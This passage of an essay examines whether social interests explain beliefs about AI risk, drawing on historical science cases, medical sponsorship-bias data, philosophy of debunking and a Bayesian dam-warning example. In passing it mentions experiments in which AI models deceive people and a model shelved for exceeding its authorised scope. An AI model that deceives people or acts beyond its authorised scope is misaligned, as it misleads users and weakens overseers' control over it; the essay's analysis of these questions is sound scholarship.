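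### Sceptics, accelerationists and insiders

Ahmed's questions apply equally to people who think the fear of catastrophe is a distraction. *AI discourse analyzed*, which sorted online opinion about AI into clusters, describes a group who believe today's models will not lead to general AI and that bias, exploited workers and environmental damage deserve more attention. They too have shared reading and a shared standard of argument, which favours documented harms over imagined ones.

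The special issue of *First Monday* is an example of how this community works. Its editors gathered papers that had been hard to publish, and the contributors reviewed one another's work in what Metcalf called a supportive process. This may have protected good papers from hostile reviewers. It also meant that people who largely shared an outlook checked each other's claims, and critics object to the same practice in AI safety. Jenna Burrell, the other editor, said that for her "optimism has become a dirty word", because people use it to shut down criticism. A member who became more hopeful about the technology might therefore hesitate to say so.

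Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that spread on Twitter from 2022 and wants AI development to go faster, make their membership unusually visible by putting "e/acc" after their names. Anyone who later changes their mind has to remove the label in front of their followers, so this movement too has a small social penalty for leaving. The label might also help a young founder find investment, because the movement has wealthy admirers. But many people probably adopted it because they already believed in technological progress, and a profile doesn't reveal whether the belief or the label came first.

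*Why They Disagree*, a study of the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" on Lex Fridman's podcast, found that the two sides disagreed even though they shared an interest in AI benefiting humanity. It classified their premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. This is a useful check on explanations of belief by group membership, because if a disagreement comes down to one causal premise, a social explanation may only need to cover why people accepted that premise.

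Insiders have described some of these effects in their own groups. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with long ties to effective altruism, wrote in 2023 that a small, intelligent community had worked hard to produce arguments for AI risk, and that no comparable community had worked as hard to find arguments against it. A fair-minded newcomer who read everything available would then come away more worried than the full set of possible arguments would justify. On this account, the imbalance arose because people who found the arguments convincing stayed to improve them while the rest went off to work on something else, not because anyone wanted status or feared losing friends.

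## Testing an interest explanation, and what it says about truth

Sempere's account of how his own community came to hear mostly one side is plausible. Barnes's picture of Bateson as a defender of the old landed order was also plausible, yet Bateson owned no land. The historical cases suggest six tests for whether an interest explanation is more than plausible.

### Six tests

An analyst should be able to identify the interest without looking at the belief. Pickering could find out what a physicist had worked on before the J/psi was discovered, whereas Barnes had to infer much of what he said about Bateson's interests from Bateson's opinions.

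If interests explain a belief, people who have much the same evidence but different interests should disagree, as Pearson and Yule did about the same kinds of table. If they agree, the evidence is probably enough to explain what they believe. The interest also has to come before the belief. Weldon had put ten years into statistics by 1900, but he may have taken it up because he already thought evolution was gradual.

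A harder test is whether the belief changes when the interest does. The explanation based on the port's fee on oil would pass this test if the merchants changed their minds about whales once the fee had gone. An interest and a belief are much less likely to change together by chance than to merely occur together.

An interest explanation should also account for particular judgements. Explaining why solicitors joined the Phrenological Society doesn't yet explain what they saw when they examined a brow. MacKenzie's account of Pearson does better, because Pearson's wish to compare the inheritance of different characteristics helps explain why he treated death from smallpox as a matter of degree.

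The analyst must then ask the same questions about the other side. Someone who asks whether worried researchers had grants before they became worried should also ask whether calm professors had company funding before they formed their view.

### How the cases score

In this table, "met" means the published evidence supports the explanation on that test, and "not met" means the evidence counts against it. The last column shows whether anyone has successfully explained both sides by the same kind of interest.

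| Belief and proposed interest | Independent evidence | Different interests, different beliefs | Interest came first | They change together | Reaches judgements | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrenology: class | Met | Met | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Met |
| Pearson's coefficient: comparing heredity | Met | Met | Met | Unknown | Met | Met |
| Pearson's eugenics: class | Not met | Not met | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
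| Biometry and Mendelism: skills | Met | Met | Unknown | Not met | Unknown | Met |
| Biometry and Mendelism: politics | Not met | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Met |
| Charm and colour: skills | Met | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Met | Met |
| Worried AI researchers: grants | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
| Calm AI professors: company money | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
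| AI company leaders: profit | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
| AI researchers: jobs and shares | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Met |
| AI communities: status and friends | Met | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |

Interest explanations work worst for company leaders, even though they have so much money at stake. The sums are on record, but either alarm or calm about AI risk could protect them, and critics usually decide which interest a leader has after hearing what he believes. Altman was also worried before he had an AI company to protect, so the belief came before the interest. A narrower explanation might work better, such as one of why each leader thinks his own company should carry on.

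The verdict on the two funding cases depends on whether the explanation is about a field or a person. The main arguments for worry are older than the grants, and most AI researchers already ignored catastrophe when companies paid for very few of their papers. So "not met" would be fair for the two fields as a whole. But the accusation is usually about individuals, and there is still no comparison of what they wrote before and after a first grant.

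Communities is marked "met" for different beliefs because the sceptical and concerned forecasters still disagreed enormously after eight weeks of reading and arguing together. But the two groups also differed in training, so the same result would support an explanation based on skills. The entry for charm under judgements is probably the most generous. Pickering identified a specific judgement, that missing particles mattered less than missing photons, but physicists could have made it simply because charm was easier to test.

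No case clearly passes the test of change. The one "not met" rests on Raymond Pearl's conversion, and one man is weak evidence. A historian could try the test on phrenology. Reform in 1832 ended the town council's control of Edinburgh's seat in parliament, which removed part of the grievance that Shapin describes. If that grievance had been keeping phrenologists convinced, some of those who gained a vote should have lost their enthusiasm over the next few years.

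### What a measured effect looks like

Medical researchers have measured how money affects published conclusions far more thoroughly than anyone has for AI. Lundh and colleagues wrote the 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review brings together 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

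| Outcome in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

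A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is nearly useless, because its interval runs from a large reduction to almost a tripling.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. Cochrane therefore concluded that the usual checks on quality cannot explain the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as through the choice of question, the analysis and the "spin" in the conclusions. A company can get a good result from an otherwise faultless trial by testing its drug against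 too low a dose of a rival's.

The fourth row is the closest to what the Edinburgh school was looking for. It compares researchers' conclusions with their own results, and the two agreed less often in sponsored studies. A company may well choose to test products that already look promising, which could explain some of the favourable results, but it doesn't so easily explain why conclusions depart from the results.

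The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called it "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's own grades, which were moderate for the evidence on whether products worked and low for the evidence on conclusions. The effect also varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven earlier studies of surgery, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker paid for the study. None of this work measured what researchers privately believed.

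A similar study of AI risk would be harder. Most drug trial reports list their funding, and trials in the same area are often similar enough for researchers to combine their results. Papers on AI risk address many different questions, and their authors seldom list past grants, past employers or shares they own. Researchers could start with one kind of work, such as experiments on whether AI models deceive people, and find out who was paying each author at the time. Readers who did not know who wrote a paper could then judge what its results showed, and the researchers could compare this judgement with the authors' own conclusion.

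If interests matter, authors with grants from worried donors should overstate the danger more often than other authors, and authors with company funding should understate it more often. Researchers would need about 200 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50 and 64 per cent. They would also need the authors' earlier work, to see whether the difference existed before they were funded.

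### Causes and truth

If such a study did find an effect, the Edinburgh school's view is that this would not show that the authors with an interest were wrong. Barnes and Bloor, in a passage that Future Based quotes, followed the rule of symmetry and treated true and false beliefs alike when it came to "the causes of their credibility". If true beliefs can have social causes too, finding a social cause for a belief cannot show that it is false.

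The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin. A child who learns from a horoscope magazine that Jupiter is the largest planet has learned something true from a bad source. But someone who knew nothing else about Jupiter would be right to want a better source before relying on the claim. The Edinburgh answer is therefore correct about truth, but it leaves open how confident a person should be in a belief after learning what caused it.

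The philosopher White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, thinks that learning what caused a belief matters less than people suppose. Some causes are also good grounds, as when he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Others have nothing to do with whether the belief is true but give no reason to doubt it. White would not know that David Hume was born in 1711, for example, if he had never studied philosophy. He suspects that people are really troubled by disagreement. If many informed people reject a view, that may be a reason to doubt it, but he thinks the reason is no stronger when the two sides also differ in background or interests.

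Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, disagrees. He gives the example of a billionaire who sincerely concludes, from sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. People are prone to motivated reasoning, in which a wish to believe something leads them to look for favourable evidence, give it too much weight or misread it, usually without noticing. The billionaire holds the belief that motivated reasoning would have given him. It would be something of a coincidence if unbiased reasoning had led him there too, so he has some evidence that he has misjudged the arguments. Worsnip concludes that the billionaire should become less confident in the belief but need not give it up.

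This also answers White's point about disagreement. When opinions divide along lines of interest, people on both sides have some reason to suspect their own reasoning, which they wouldn't have if opinions divided at random. Nobody has a similar motive to believe that Hume was born in 1711.

White's defenders can say that the billionaire should look at the arguments. If they are good, he should keep his belief and, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin said of beliefs that come from upbringing, count it as luck that he was inclined towards the right answer. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, has a good reply. She imagines an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that keeping pets helps chronically ill patients. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants hidden cues that made the data look convincing. You can't reassure yourself by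 remembering how convincing the data were, because you would remember that whether or not you saw the cues.

Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that does not rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error is not enough. The experimenter might also have seen hidden cues at some time, but she has no particular reason to think she did.

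On AI risk, people have few independent reasons of this strength. The participant in Vavova's experiment knows that the cues affected about half the group, but there is no comparable figure for how many AI researchers have changed their minds because of grants or shares. Worsnip could answer that motivated reasoning is so common that a convenient belief is suspicious even without such figures. But his argument works only if the belief is more convenient than its opposite. If a company could profit from either alarm or calm, any opinion its chief executive held would look convenient, so there would be no coincidence to explain.

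Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning what influenced a belief is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi thinks this discovery can still be a reason to investigate further. That seems right for a researcher who notices that her opinion suits her employer. She can reread the best arguments against her opinion, or ask someone with different interests to check her work.

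Most people notice such influences more quickly in others than in themselves. We often reject what other people tell us because we think they are biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, doubts that this is reasonable as often as we suppose. How much we should discount someone's word depends on how often they would have said the same thing if it were false.

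### What an interested warning is worth

In a hypothetical region, 1,000 villages each sit below an old dam, and 100 of the dams are dangerous. A villager who knows only this should put the chance that her own dam is dangerous at 10 per cent. A firm that makes its money from repairs inspects all the dams. It warns 90 of the 100 villages below dangerous dams, but it also warns 540 of the 900 below safe ones. Of its 630 warnings, 90 are correct, so a villager who receives one should raise her estimate only to about 14 per cent.

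Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(danger | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

Here 0.1 is the villager's original estimate, 0.9 is the chance of a warning if the dam is dangerous, and 0.6 is the chance of a warning if it is safe.

Now suppose that a different firm inspects the dams. It collects tolls on the roads that run across them, and must close a road whenever it issues a warning. It is therefore slower to warn, and issues warnings for only 50 of the dangerous dams and 45 of the safe ones. But 50 of its 95 warnings are correct, so a warning from this firm should raise the villager's estimate to about 53 per cent. Although the toll firm misses half the dangerous dams, its warnings are far more informative than the repair firm's because so few safe dams trigger them.

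A third firm sends every village the same warning without looking at the dam. Its warning is no evidence about the dam's condition, so the villager's estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It shouldn't fall below that, since the firm's wish to sell repairs doesn't make the dam any safer. People often make this mistake when they conclude that there is no danger because someone profits from the warning.

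A villager can also learn from a firm's silence. The repair firm gives no warning to 10 villages below dangerous dams and 360 below safe ones, so a villager who hears nothing from it can lower her estimate of the chance that her dam is dangerous to under 3 per cent. If she hears nothing from the toll firm, her estimate should fall only to between 5 and 6 per cent.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was more like a warning from the toll firm, because the company gave up sales by doing so. But nobody knows how often the company would hold back a model that was safe enough to release, and people who disagree about its motives will estimate this differently. Shelving a model because it exceeded its authorised scope is also much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about that model.

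These calculations assume that the villager has only the firm's word. If the repair firm tells her that water is coming through the foot of the dam, she can go and look. Once she has seen the water, the firm's wish for a contract has no bearing on whether it is there. Similarly, Yule could redo the sums to show that the coefficient for eye colour changed with the dividing line, without settling what Pearson's politics were. Someone's interest can be a reason to discount their testimony, but it can't refute an argument that others can check.

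The firm's interest is still a reason to ask what it left out. It may not have mentioned that water also seeps through hundreds of sound dams, and the villager would need another engineer to tell her that. The same is true of an experiment in which an AI model lies. Anyone with the transcripts can count the lies, but a critic may have to run the control condition that was left out. No one can check a forecast for 2100 in this way, so anyone who relies on one depends much more on the forecaster's judgement and has more reason to care about the forecaster's interests.
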